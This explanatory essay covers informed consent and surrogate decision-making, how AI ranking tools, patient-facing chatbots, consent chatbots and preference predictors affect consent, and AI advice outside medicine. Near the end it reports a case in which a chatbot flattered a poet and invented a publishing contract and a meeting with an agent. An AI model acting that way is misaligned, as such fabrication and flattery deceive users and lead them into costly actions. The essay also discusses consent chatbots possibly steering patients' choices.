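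A raw agreement score such as 68 percent can be misleading when most patients want the same thing. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* asked 200 pairs of patients and surrogates about treatment for a stroke. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, surrogates predicted correctly for 192 patients, or 96 percent. But 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who guessed "yes" every time would have been right more often. The patients who would have refused the drug were the ones who most needed a surrogate who knew them, and surrogates identified only one of those five.

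Later research hasn't found much improvement. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a 2024 review, found a median agreement of 71 percent, with a range of 33 to 100 percent. In a few of the studies it reviewed, talking about the patient's wishes beforehand was associated with better predictions, but Shalowitz and colleagues found no benefit from one-off conversations. According to *I Wish I Knew*, a 2025 study of older couples, such discussions seem only to make surrogates less likely to say they don't know. If so, they may make surrogates more confident without making them more accurate.

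Many surrogates focus more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences; 78 percent did in a study cited in *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates liked the idea of algorithms that predict what a patient would want, but a common view was that surrogates should still decide how to use the prediction.

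There are reasons to keep relatives in the role despite these results. The studies compare a surrogate's guess with what a healthy or mildly ill person imagines wanting, and that person might change their mind by the time they need the treatment. Doctors also don't reliably carry out the wishes patients have stated, and a relative at the bedside may notice the mistake. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* describes a study in which the orders in the medical record matched patients' expressed preferences only 30.2 percent of the time.

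Some patients also care more about who decides than about whether that person guesses correctly. The man with prostate cancer might rather have his wife choose, and perhaps get it wrong, than have her follow instructions he wrote ten years earlier. He can settle this while he still has capacity by appointing her and telling her whether to follow his stated wishes strictly or use her own judgement.

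## What happens to consent when an AI system advises the doctor?

The man with prostate cancer may be getting advice from software without knowing it. Cohen (2020), in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a doctor who recommends removing a patient's prostate and spends a long time explaining the operation, including the risks of impotence and incontinence. She doesn't mention that she based her recommendation on an AI system, which analysed his age, tumour size and other details from his health record and favoured surgery over monitoring. If he agrees, he knows about the operation and its risks, but not where the advice came from.

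An AI system's advice to a doctor can rest on an assumption about what counts as a good result for the patient, made before the doctor has asked him. This can be a problem for consent even though patients rarely know how their doctors reach a recommendation anyway.

### From the model to the patient

Most medical AI systems learn from the records of past patients to predict what will happen to new ones, and their developers have to choose which outcome to predict. Cohen describes software, studied by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, that American hospitals commonly used to select patients for extra care. Its developers had trained it to predict how much each patient would cost, assuming that sicker patients cost more. But Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them. The software therefore underestimated their needs, a flaw that an ordinary doctor or hospital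 could hardly have discovered.

The system then has to turn its predictions into advice. *Computer knows best?* (McDougall, 2019) gives the example of Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that specialists at a New York cancer hospital helped train. Watson sorted treatments for each patient into green (recommended), amber (worth considering) and red (not recommended). The doctor could also read about side effects, but the system ranked the treatments by disease-free survival, meaning how long patients live without their cancer returning.

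McDougall objects that a ranking like this takes the decision about what matters away from the patient. Some people would give up months of life to avoid a harsh treatment, but they get the same list as everyone else with their disease. The doctor and patient may not notice the value judgement, because the list looks like a calculation of the right answer. For the man with prostate cancer, the ranking would depend almost entirely on the measure chosen. Monitoring leaves the cancer where it is, so a ranking by disease-free survival would put it last almost by definition.

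The ProtecT figures show how much depends on this choice. Out of every 100 men, surgery rather than monitoring spared about 4 from having their cancer spread, but left about 12 fewer able to have intercourse at seven years. Let *w* be how many times worse a man thinks it would be for his cancer to spread than to lose his erections. If he cares only about these two outcomes, surgery is better for him when

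4*w* > 12

or when he thinks spread is more than three times as bad. A man who puts *w* at 2 should choose monitoring and a man who puts it at 10 should choose surgery. A system that ranks treatments only by how well they prevent spread will recommend surgery to both.

One could reply to McDougall that a ranked list is only advice, which the patient can still reject. McDougall answers that the patient's values then come in only as a reaction to someone else's ranking. The study of American veterans with prostate cancer supports this worry, since their treatment followed their urologists' recommendations rather than their own earlier preferences.

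Another reply is that patients' values can be an input. McDougall agrees and calls for "value-flexible" systems that rank options by each patient's goals. The man could enter something like his *w* before the system ranked anything. That might well improve on ordinary practice, since the veterans' urologists seldom asked how important sex was to the patient. But many patients have no settled answer, and a number typed in before the appointment could look more definite than it is. Developers would also still choose which outcomes patients can rate. The veteran who chose monitoring because he couldn't miss work would get no help from a system with no data on time off work.

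### What the doctor can explain

Doctors often see only the system's conclusion. *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) describes a radiologist whose software gives a lung nodule an 87 percent chance of being cancer and produces a heat map of the parts of the scan that influenced the result. When her patient asks how the software reached that result, she can't tell him, because the map doesn't show what the software found in those areas. Other explanation methods list the most influential factors without showing how they combined. Some produce plausible explanations that don't match how the model reached its result.

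Even a doctor who checks the software's work may not be giving an independent opinion. In a study of mammogram reading, incorrect AI suggestions led radiologists at every level of experience towards the wrong diagnosis. A patient who hears that his urologist and the software both favour surgery may think he has two independent opinions. But if the urologist saw the software's recommendation before making up her mind, her agreement adds much less than it seems to.

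Ankolekar thinks patients mostly don't need to know how an algorithm works. A useful explanation would cover what the system recommends and for which decision, its confidence level and what that means in practice, where it is known to perform badly, and what the alternatives are. For a preference-sensitive decision, the doctor should add what the ranking is designed to maximise. In a few seconds, the doctor can say, "The computer puts surgery first because it looks only at whether the cancer spreads", and a man who cares about other things can act on that information.

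### Does consent law require doctors to mention the AI?

Under the patient standard, doctors must disclose what a reasonable patient would find significant. Cohen asks whether this includes the use of AI, and compares it with several things that American courts have already considered or that patients would plainly want to know.

| If using the AI is like... | Must the doctor mention it? | Weakness of the comparison |
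|---|---|---|
| Remembering a lecture or a journal article | No | An article is only one influence, while a doctor may adopt the AI's advice automatically |
| Consulting a Magic 8-Ball | Yes | Doctors can have good evidence that an AI system works, even if nobody can explain how |
| Letting another doctor stand in | Yes | The cases mostly concern surgery, and the patient's own doctor usually still makes the recommendation |
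| Having a financial interest in the treatment | Yes | Hospitals usually adopt AI to help patients, though some may do it to save money |
| Lacking experience with a procedure | Sometimes | Many courts require this only if the patient asks |

Cohen concludes that American doctors will generally not be liable for failing to mention AI that helped them form a recommendation. He thinks a claim would be more plausible if the system was opaque, largely made the decision, or was used to cut costs. A doctor who falsely denied using AI when a patient asked would also have a weaker defense, but few patients know to ask. Five years later, the law professor Sara Gerke reached much the same view in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), adding that there was still little case law.

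Surveys of what patients find significant can't fully settle the legal question of whether doctors must tell patients about their use of AI. Cohen points out that people's reactions to AI depend partly on how common they think it is, which depends on whether doctors have to disclose it. A disclosure rule that singles out AI may make it seem alarming.

In Britain, under *Montgomery*, a urologist would have to tell her patient about software that added a material risk, perhaps because its developers had tested it on few men like him. A patient's general dislike of AI doesn't obviously create such a risk. The review *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* suggests that existing law in the United States, Britain and Germany can deal with AI through familiar ideas such as material risk. It recommends telling patients in plain language about any AI-ranked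 list of options.

Cohen's comparison with a journal article works well for the bare fact that a doctor used software and less well for a ranking that assumes a goal the patient may not share. But a urologist who cares only about stopping the cancer's spread makes the same assumption without software, and her patient has just as much reason to want to know about it.

### Telling patients, asking them, or neither

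The law sets a minimum, and doctors may have an ethical duty to tell patients more. The most common argument against such a duty is that doctors don't tell patients about other decision-support tools. Mello, Char and Xu (2025), in *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools*, cite machines that interpret heart tracings and calculators that estimate risk from fixed rules. A participant in the focus group study *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* asked whether surgeons should also seek permission for each type of suture.

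Mello and colleagues don't think doctors should disclose every tool. That could overwhelm patients and erode their trust, according to Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*. Their framework rests on two questions, which Mello, in *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, sets out in slides for health workers:

- How great is the risk of physical harm, considering how serious an error could be and how likely it is to reach the patient?
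- Could the patient do anything useful with the information, such as opt out or act differently?

Depending on the answers, the hospital should ask the patient's permission, simply tell him, or do neither. Mello's slides describe an imaginary hospital where software checks patients' records every 15 minutes for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A missed case could kill someone, but a patient recovering from surgery can't do much if he learns that software is monitoring his blood pressure. The man choosing a prostate treatment has more use for such information, because he can ask what the system left out or see another urologist who doesn't use it.

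This also answers the argument about sutures. A patient has little use for a list of sutures, but it helps him to know that someone has ranked his options by a single outcome. The argument from other decision support may even be a reason for more disclosure. If an older risk calculator steers a patient towards surgery in the same way, his doctor should probably explain that too.

Mello lists six things to disclose, including what the tool does, the clinician's role, how the hospital monitors the tool's performance and any choice the patient has about its use. The list doesn't explicitly include what the tool is designed to maximise, although explaining what the tool does could cover this.

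Telling patients about an AI system doesn't make it safe. In *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* (2025), Spector-Bagdady and London warn against confusing respect for patients' choices with the duties to benefit them and treat them fairly. No patient could have discovered from a consent form that the software Obermeyer studied was biased against Black patients. Hospitals and regulators have to look for such faults before doctors use a system, and patients' consent can't replace that work.

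Disclosure is patchy even in research, where an ethics committee normally reviews the consent form. *Informed Consent Disclosures and Minimum Requirements in AI Clinical Trials* (2026) examined public consent forms from 114 trials involving AI. It found that 58 percent did not disclose the type of AI or what it was for, and 18 percent mentioned no risks at all. The forms participants signed may have differed from the public versions.

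### The law in late 2026

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act has required that patients know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*. This covers a chatbot that takes a patient's medical history, but not software that only the doctor sees. Italy goes further by requiring doctors to tell patients whenever they use AI in their care (Law 132/2025, Article 7).

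The AI Act also has stricter rules for high-risk systems, which include many medical ones. Article 86 limits the right to an explanation to the uses listed in Annex III, such as emergency triage, whereas diagnostic software usually counts as high-risk because it is a medical device. Ankolekar reads the high-risk rules more broadly, as giving patients a legal basis for seeking an explanation of AI-driven recommendations. An amending law has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

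European patients may also rely on the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. Its Article 22 protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" and entitles them to meaningful information about the logic involved. But a doctor nearly always makes the formal decision, so Article 22 seldom applies. Ankolekar calls this a paradox, because the human oversight that should protect patients weakens their claim to an explanation. If a urologist accepts whatever the software ranks first, the software has in effect made the decision, but her patient may have no right to know how.

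In the United States, state legislatures can require more than the courts do, and California and Texas have passed laws on telling patients about AI. Utah has started to let AI act without a doctor. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Mello, 2026) describes a pilot scheme, announced in January 2026, that allows an AI agent to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, with doctors validating its actions at first. The 2025 framework doesn't cover such systems. According to Stanford Health Policy's announcement of the framework (2025), Mello and colleagues focused on tools with human oversight because autonomous AI was rare in health care.

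China has no settled rule on how much doctors must say about AI when they explain a treatment under Article 1219 of the Civil Code. Zhang (2026), in *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China*, worries that doctors will either protect themselves by telling patients everything, which would make patients anxious, or not mention the AI at all. Zhang proposes sorting medical AI into four levels, according to how autonomous it is and how much it affects the relationship between doctor and patient. The duty to inform and the liability for mistakes would depend on the level. This is sensible in principle, but the same software could belong to different levels in different clinics, because one doctor may question its advice while another just follows it.

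### What patients want to know

Most patients say they want to know about AI in their care. In American surveys that Mello and colleagues cite, 63 percent of adults said it was very true that they would want to be notified, and 60 percent said they would be uncomfortable with their doctor relying on AI. In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, two-thirds of the participants (28 people) thought it important to be told about every use, though some of them cared much less about being told when AI was used for appointment scheduling than for diagnosis or surgery.

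Patients may want to be informed about AI more than they want a right to opt out of it. Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues (2026), in *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, surveyed and interviewed about 20 members of hospital patient councils in one American health network. On a scale from 1 to 5, they averaged 4.48 for the view that all patients should be informed and 3.33 for a right to opt out. They strongly rejected letting AI alone decide on treatment, with an average of 1.38.

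Some patients see AI as the doctor's business. In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, one man compared his doctor to a plumber, whose tools he wouldn't ask about. Another wanted to know when AI had influenced the doctor's opinion. The plumber comparison is reasonable for diagnosis, where the patient wants the right answer. It fits the choice of treatment less well, because that choice also depends on the patient's preferences, which the doctor's tools don't determine.

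Stein and colleagues conclude that doctors needn't tell patients when they override the AI. They argue that patients expect doctors to make the final judgement, and that doctors already settle conflicts between scans and blood tests without explaining each one. That seems right when the doctor thinks the software has misread a scan. But if the software ranks monitoring first and the urologist recommends surgery, the disagreement may show the man that he has a real choice. If another urologist had disagreed with her, he would want to know. The people interviewed were an unusual group, since 95 percent were white and 81 percent had degrees.

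The effect of disclosure on trust is less clear. Mello's slides list two possibilities, that telling patients might create distrust and that candour builds trust. Surveys show that people are wary of AI, but not how patients react when a doctor they know explains what the software did and why she agrees with it.

There is also little evidence on whether AI makes doctors share decisions more or less. *AI and shared decision-making* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 78 studies published up to June 2025, few of which can show what happens in a real consultation. (The abstract gives 66, but the percentages fit 78.) Thirty were conceptual papers and 18 were reviews. Another 20 were observational, but these mostly asked doctors and patients about their attitudes. Only six were experiments, and six more were plans for studies.

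Giorgetti and colleagues are still fairly hopeful, partly because AI could make clinics more efficient. But saving time may not help much, since longer consultations in the Dutch hospital study had only slightly higher OPTION scores. A ranked list might remind a urologist to mention monitoring, or it might make her feel that the question is already settled. Researchers could test this by recording the same doctors with and without the software and counting how often they ask patients what matters to them.

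## Do patients decide better when they consult an AI system themselves?

A man whose urologist has recommended surgery can type his biopsy results into a chatbot that evening and ask about them for as long as he likes. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier surveys in which one in six American adults consulted a chatbot about health at least once a month, and the share is probably higher now. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reports that health has become one of the most common topics people ask chatbots about.

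*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) analysed 15,555 health conversations with ChatGPT in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. General health information was the most common subject in every country, and questions about symptoms or managing a condition made up roughly another third. Between 46 and 64 percent of the conversations concerned the user's own health. Some of the rest were on behalf of dependents, including 11 percent of women's health conversations in Nigeria.

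### Explaining a consent form and preparing questions

A patient can paste a consent form into a chatbot and ask it to rewrite the form in plain language or explain any sentence he doesn't understand. Chatbots seem to be good at plain language. *Applications of DeepSeek in Medicine*, a review of research on a Chinese large language model, describes a test in which DeepSeek-R1 produced the most readable material about spinal surgery. In another test, it explained knee ligament surgery more clearly than ChatGPT but less completely. A simpler explanation may therefore leave out something the patient needs.

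Researchers have rarely checked whether patients understand more after consulting an AI system, and a good readability score doesn't show that they do. A review found 105 papers on using DeepSeek to educate or communicate with patients, and only one was a randomised trial.

Interactive programs did well in the 2020 review of ways to improve consent, so there is some reason to expect chatbots to help. But a man who wrongly believes that being fit will keep him from leaking urine has no reason to ask about it, and a chatbot that only answers his questions won't uncover his mistake. He could ask the chatbot to quiz him on the form and correct his answers, which would be a rough version of teach-back.

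Using a chatbot to prepare questions for the doctor seems safer, because the doctor can correct its mistakes. The man might ask the chatbot what other treatments exist for a cancer like his and learn about monitoring, even if his urologist never mentioned it. If the chatbot suggests a treatment that doesn't suit him, the urologist can explain why in a minute or two.

In *Integrating Generative AI Into Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support* (2026), Dullabh, Zott and colleagues describe a study in which patients considering knee replacement saw AI as one more source of information that could help them understand their own risks. They also warn that people with little experience of technology may find such tools disempowering. A list of good questions won't help a patient who is too afraid of seeming difficult to ask them.

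### The Oxford study

Bean and colleagues, most at the University of Oxford, tested whether chatbots help members of the public work out what is wrong with them and where to get help. Between August and October 2024 they recruited 1,298 British adults and asked each person to treat one or two of ten medical stories as their own. The conditions ranged from a cold to bleeding around the brain. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each story, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors had listed the conditions worth considering.

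The researchers randomly assigned some participants to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they normally would at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. The researchers also gave the stories directly to the models.

heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* reports that AI models working alone named at least one relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time, while people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases. The control group did better than the people using the models, at 47 percent.

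Choosing the right level of care was harder for both the models and the participants. The models alone chose correctly 56.3 percent of the time. People with a chatbot scored about the same as the control group. Across all participants, 43 percent of answers were right, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing. Both groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

| Stage | Cases with at least one relevant condition |
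|---|---|
| Model reads the whole story | 91–99%, depending on the model |
| Model mentions it while talking to a participant | 66–73% |
| Participant names it at the end | Under 34.5% |
| Control group names it at the end | 47% |

The first drop happened partly because participants left out relevant information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16, the user's first message gave only some of the information the model needed. Users mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. A doctor would have asked about other symptoms, since patients often don't know which ones matter.

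The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. The model correctly told one to get emergency care but advised the other to lie down in a dark room.

In the second, more surprising drop, at least half of the participants whose chatbot mentioned a relevant condition seem to have left it out of their answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 percent were right. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7 percent were right, so they would have done almost as well by picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

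The participants weren't ill, and they earned £2.25 for taking part. Someone with a real headache might describe it better and read the answer more carefully, or might be too frightened to do either. But the control group wasn't ill either, so the absence of real illness doesn't easily explain why that group did better.

### Have newer models fixed the problem?

The models in the Oxford study are now old, and newer ones do better on some tests. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) collected 211 questions based on mistakes that models had made in such conversations. GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 each answered at least 39 percent correctly, while GPT-4o answered at most 15 percent correctly. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* (Brown, 2025) reports a small test with ten imaginary patients. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised all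 five emergencies, while the NHS's online symptom checker underestimated one.

Other tests are less encouraging. HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* reports that researchers led by Marvin Kopka tried 22 versions of ChatGPT on 45 real cases and found that high exam scores did not lead to reliable advice about where to seek care. Healthcare in Europe's *Reasoning like a human* describes the usual error as sending people with minor problems to a doctor or hospital. Too little caution can also be a problem. heise online's *ChatGPT Health* reports mixed results from a test of OpenAI's health chatbot with 960 queries based on 60 cases, including weaknesses in medical emergencies and suicide prevention.

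*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* also found little sign of steady improvement in real conversations. The share of high-risk conversations rose with each generation from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. More than half of the users in every country received at least one high-risk response. However, users were not randomly assigned to models. People may have brought harder questions to newer models as they came to trust them, and questions about symptoms or care were high-risk more often (33 to 48 percent) than general ones (8 to 12 percent).

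None of these studies tested what members of the public decided after using a newer model. Bean and colleagues showed why testing with real people matters by repeating their experiment with GPT-4o playing the patients. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, far more often than real people did, and their performance on a particular story did not predict how well people did on it. One of the Oxford researchers, a GP, writes in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain. That may be right, but the evidence is indirect.

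The Oxford participants might have done better if the models had asked them better questions. More medical knowledge probably wouldn't have helped much, since the models could already name a relevant condition 95 percent of the time. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), junior doctors and language models each questioned a simulated patient about 60 difficult cases. The doctors reached the right diagnosis in 48 percent of cases and the models in 27 percent, and the doctors needed fewer exchanges.

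A much bigger trial finished in China in July 2025. According to its registry entry, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, it enrolled 6,360 people and compared DeepSeek with a search engine. Its results should show whether the Oxford findings hold for another model and another country.

### Checking a doctor's advice

A chatbot used as a second opinion does best with clear factual questions. *Evaluating search engines and large language models for answering health questions* (2025) tested seven models on 150 such questions. The models answered about 80 percent correctly, compared with 50 to 70 percent for search engines. The man with prostate cancer could reasonably ask a chatbot how often surgery causes incontinence and compare the answer with what his urologist told him.

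The chatbot's agreement with the urologist is weaker evidence than it looks, because it may have been trained on the same studies and guidelines that she relies on. The man can also bias the answer by asking, "My urologist says I need surgery, is she right?" He would do better to describe his case without mentioning her recommendation, and to copy the details from his biopsy report so that he doesn't leave any out.

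One in five answers would still be wrong, and laypeople have trouble telling which. In a small study in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five doctors and ten laypeople rated three models' answers to 30 medical questions from Reddit. The doctors saw clear differences between the models, but the laypeople rated them all favourably. However, the doctors scored accuracy and possible harm, while the laypeople scored how clear, useful and trustworthy the answers seemed, which are the qualities a patient would have to go by.

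A confident tone makes this worse. Dullabh and colleagues say that patients may mistake it for accuracy, and one of the Oxford participants explained a decision by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". Citations can also mislead people. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered questions about skin conditions with a model's help. Their accuracy improved overall, but they were much worse at resisting a wrong answer when it came with a supporting citation. Patients would presumably find this even harder.

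Another Oxford participant held back some information and used it later to test the chatbot's suggestions. This is a sensible way for a layperson to check an expert, but it works only if the layperson already knows which details should matter.

The stories in the Oxford study had right answers, so participants would have gained from a chatbot that ended with one clear recommendation. A man choosing between treatments for early prostate cancer might not benefit from one, because a single recommendation can hide the same kind of value judgement as a ranked list. He would learn more by asking the chatbot why a man in his position might choose each option. If its answer conflicts with a fact his urologist gave him, he can ask her or another doctor about it.

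### Should a chatbot handle the consent conversation?

Patients can consult a chatbot on their own initiative, but a hospital could also ask them to use one as part of giving consent. Jemima Allen, Brian Earp and colleagues considered this in their 2024 paper "Consent-GPT". They pointed out that surgeons already delegate much of the consent process to junior doctors, who often lack the time and knowledge to do it well.

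Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025), in *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, defend a version with four steps:

1. The doctor talks to the patient about his goals and introduces the chatbot.
2. The patient discusses the treatment with the chatbot at home, for as long as he likes.
3. The system writes a report on his questions and worries and on anything he may have misunderstood.
4. The doctor reads the report, talks to him about the gaps and asks for his consent.

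Allen and colleagues base their argument on scaffolded autonomy, the theory that people depend on outside supports to make decisions that are truly their own. Sensible house buyers, for example, look at websites, ask relatives and hire a lawyer as well as talking to an estate agent, and the decision is still theirs. Allen and colleagues think a chatbot could support a patient in the same way by helping him work out what a vague value such as "quality of life" means for the choice in front of him.

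The practical advantages are easier to accept than the theory. A chatbot can explain an operation at any hour in the patient's own language. Patients can ask it questions they think are trivial without feeling that they are wasting a doctor's time. Surgeons vary a good deal in which risks they mention, and a chatbot could cover the same list with everyone. Allen and colleagues suggest that more patients might refuse treatment, because nobody is in the room to disappoint. Few patients say they would openly disagree with a doctor, so some extra refusals could be a good sign.

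It is less clear who would be responsible if the chatbot left out a serious risk. Under *Montgomery*, the duty to make patients aware of material risks falls on the doctor, and German law requires the explanation to take place in a conversation with her. The fourth step is supposed to catch errors, but doctors often miss them. Dullabh and colleagues describe a study in which primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained mistakes. More than half of the doctors failed to find and fix every mistake, and 35 to 45 percent sent faulty messages unedited.

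A doctor who only reads the chatbot's report is relying on the chatbot to detect what it explained badly. She would do better to check the patient's understanding herself with teach-back. That takes time, and a hospital that bought the software to save time may be tempted to shorten this step first. Patients may also click through the chatbot's explanation without reading it, as they do with terms and conditions. A text chatbot also can't see signs of distress such as crying.

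The hardest problem to detect is steering. A chatbot that asks a man "How important is it to you to be rid of the cancer?" before it mentions side effects may push him towards surgery, and its developer might profit from that. Allen and colleagues accept that some influence is unavoidable, since the options have to be presented in some order, and they point out that surgeons steer patients too. They argue that steering is easier to correct in software, because a hospital can search thousands of transcripts for slanted wording and fix it, which it can't easily do with a surgeon. This is a good argument about software the hospital controls, but it doesn't apply to a chatbot on the patient's own phone.

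A difference in choices between patients who use the chatbot and those who don't isn't enough to show steering, because a chatbot that works well should also change choices by helping patients understand more. Allen and colleagues therefore suggest checking whether patients' choices match the values they stated earlier, whether those choices stay the same on reflection, and whether patients can explain them. A thoroughly steered patient might still pass the last two checks. A hospital could test for steering more directly by randomly varying whether the chatbot presents surgery or monitoring first. If the order changes what men choose, the chatbot is influencing them through something other than the facts.

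Allen and colleagues also consider "autonomy atrophy", the worry that doctors and patients will lose skills they no longer practise. They compare it to Socrates' complaint in Plato's *Phaedrus* that writing would weaken people's memories, and reply that writing was well worth the loss. Most patients consent to major surgery too rarely to have much skill to lose. The worry is more serious for doctors, because a doctor who seldom explains operations herself will become a poor judge of whether the chatbot has explained one properly.

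A chatbot could help patients who use it before talking to their doctor. The case for letting it replace that conversation is much weaker, at least until trials show that patients come away understanding their treatment.

### Predicting what a patient would choose

An AI system might also predict a patient's decision. Philosophers and bioethicists first proposed doing this with surveys. If most people of a patient's age and background would refuse a ventilator, the system would predict that he would too. Critics objected that this treats him as a member of a group and ignores his own reasons.

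In 2024 Earp and colleagues proposed a "personalised patient preference predictor" to answer that objection. Developers would further train a language model on material from the patient, such as his emails and past treatment decisions. If he had a stroke and could no longer decide, doctors could use the model to predict what he would have wanted.

Relatives guess patients' wishes correctly only about two-thirds of the time, so a system that infers those wishes from patients' own messages may well do better. But the system was a proposal, and it would be difficult to show that it works. As with relatives' guesses, high overall accuracy could hide errors about patients with unusual wishes. Many people have never written about ventilators, so the system would have to infer their views from messages about other things. What someone wrote at 50 may also be a poor guide to what they want at 80.

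Even an accurate prediction wouldn't settle who should decide, since the patient may prefer to leave the choice to his wife. The prediction could still help her, particularly if she can see the messages it is based on and check whether he was joking or later changed his mind.

The same system might help patients who can decide for themselves, but its predictions can't replace their consent. Suppose it gives an 85 percent chance that the man with prostate cancer would choose monitoring. He might find this useful as a prompt to ask himself whether it is true. But if his urologist books the monitoring because of the prediction, the man hasn't authorised it, however accurate the prediction is.

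He may also not have formed a preference yet for the system to find. Allen and colleagues, writing about consent chatbots, use the term "formative autonomy" for the way people settle what they value by making choices. A man who has never had cancer may discover how much he fears it only when he has to decide whether to live with it. His old emails can't show how he feels about that decision, because he wrote them before he faced it.

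The patient could decide to follow the prediction anyway, just as he could let his urologist choose, as long as he can still refuse the recommendation. The prediction would then be very hard to test. If the system predicts that he would choose monitoring, and he chooses it for that reason, the prediction will be correct whether or not it was based on anything about him.

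## Can the medical model keep people in charge of AI-advised decisions outside medicine?

A man with prostate cancer can have the final say over surgery without knowing much about it, partly because several of his protections don't depend on what he knows. His urologist has legal duties to him and could lose their licence. He faces one large decision that he can consider separately from others. He usually has weeks to think about it, he can ask another urologist, and the surgery won't go ahead if he refuses.

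People who get advice from an AI system about money, work or government business may have only some of these protections.

| What a patient relies on | Household | Official | Company board |
|---|---|---|---|
| An adviser with legal duties and a licence | Not with a general chatbot | The official has duties, but the software has no licence | Directors have duties, but the software has no licence |
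| Few, separable decisions | Yes for a mortgage, no for daily spending | Separable, but often very many | Yes for a merger, no for thousands of prices |
| Time to decide | Usually | Often minutes | Yes, unless rivals move faster |
| Independent experts | Yes, if the family can pay | Seldom for each case | Yes, though they may use similar AI |
| A refusal that takes effect | Usually, sometimes at a price | Yes for the official, often not for the person affected | Yes, but rivals may gain |

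*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) describes a security guard in Guangdong, China, who wrote poems and discussed them with a chatbot for months. The chatbot praised them, claimed to have negotiated a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan, and told him where to meet an agent to sign it. Nobody came, because the chatbot had made up both the contract and the appointment. He printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took a train to the chatbot company's office to ask for an explanation. A doctor who invented a treatment could lose her licence, but no professional was responsible for what the chatbot told him.

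Prostate surgery has a date and a consent form, but a family that lets an AI system manage its money faces hundreds of small choices, such as which bill to pay first and how much to save. None seems worth a long conversation, yet together they may settle whether the family can ever afford to move. The family could approve every choice and still enter its future through inertia or circumstance, which Ji calls "drifting", a word borrowed from the philosopher Ullmann-Margalit.

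Officials often lack time. American child protection agencies deal with four million calls a year, and *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes social workers who have only minutes to choose which families to investigate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that people who have to approve every decision start rubber-stamping when there are too many decisions.

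A company board can afford a second opinion when its AI system recommends buying a rival, but that opinion adds little if the consultants put the same figures into a similar model. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect human expertise to become scarcer too, because firms and workers have less reason to invest in skills that AI may soon replace.

A defendant can't refuse a judge's use of a risk score the way a patient can refuse surgery. In *Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), Loomis objected to the use of COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The state's supreme court let judges use COMPAS scores as long as they remained free to ignore them.

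### Deciding for other people

Consent protects a person's control over their own body, and a patient who foolishly refuses surgery bears most of the harm. A social worker who ignores a warning about a child has no similar right to be wrong, because the child bears the harm. The same is true of directors who risk their employees' jobs on a system's advice, or who reject good advice out of pride.

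Officials and directors therefore resemble surrogates more than patients. Keeping an official in charge of an algorithm does nothing by itself for the people affected, who may not know that anyone is making a decision about them. In the county that Grimon and Mills studied, many families social workers decided not to visit never learned that anyone had reported them.

### Consent to privacy notices

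Websites ask for consent far more often than hospitals do. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) invited 543 students to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. A "quick join" button let students skip the privacy policy, and 74 percent used it. The rest spent an average of 73 seconds on the policy, which takes about half an hour to read. Students spent 51 seconds on the terms of service, which take about 16 minutes, according to a summary on the website of the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada. Those who felt overloaded with information were less likely to read the terms.

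The terms included a trap clause under which users "immediately assign their first-born child" to the network, as quoted by Sovern, a contributor to a consumer law blog. In a later study, 77.6 percent of participants agreed to NameDrop's privacy policy without opening it, and 83.4 percent accepted terms that demanded a kidney or another body part, according to York University's news site YFile. Some participants may have noticed the clause and assumed that no court would enforce it. But the students in the first study spent an average of 51 seconds on the terms, which suggests that most of them never reached the clause.

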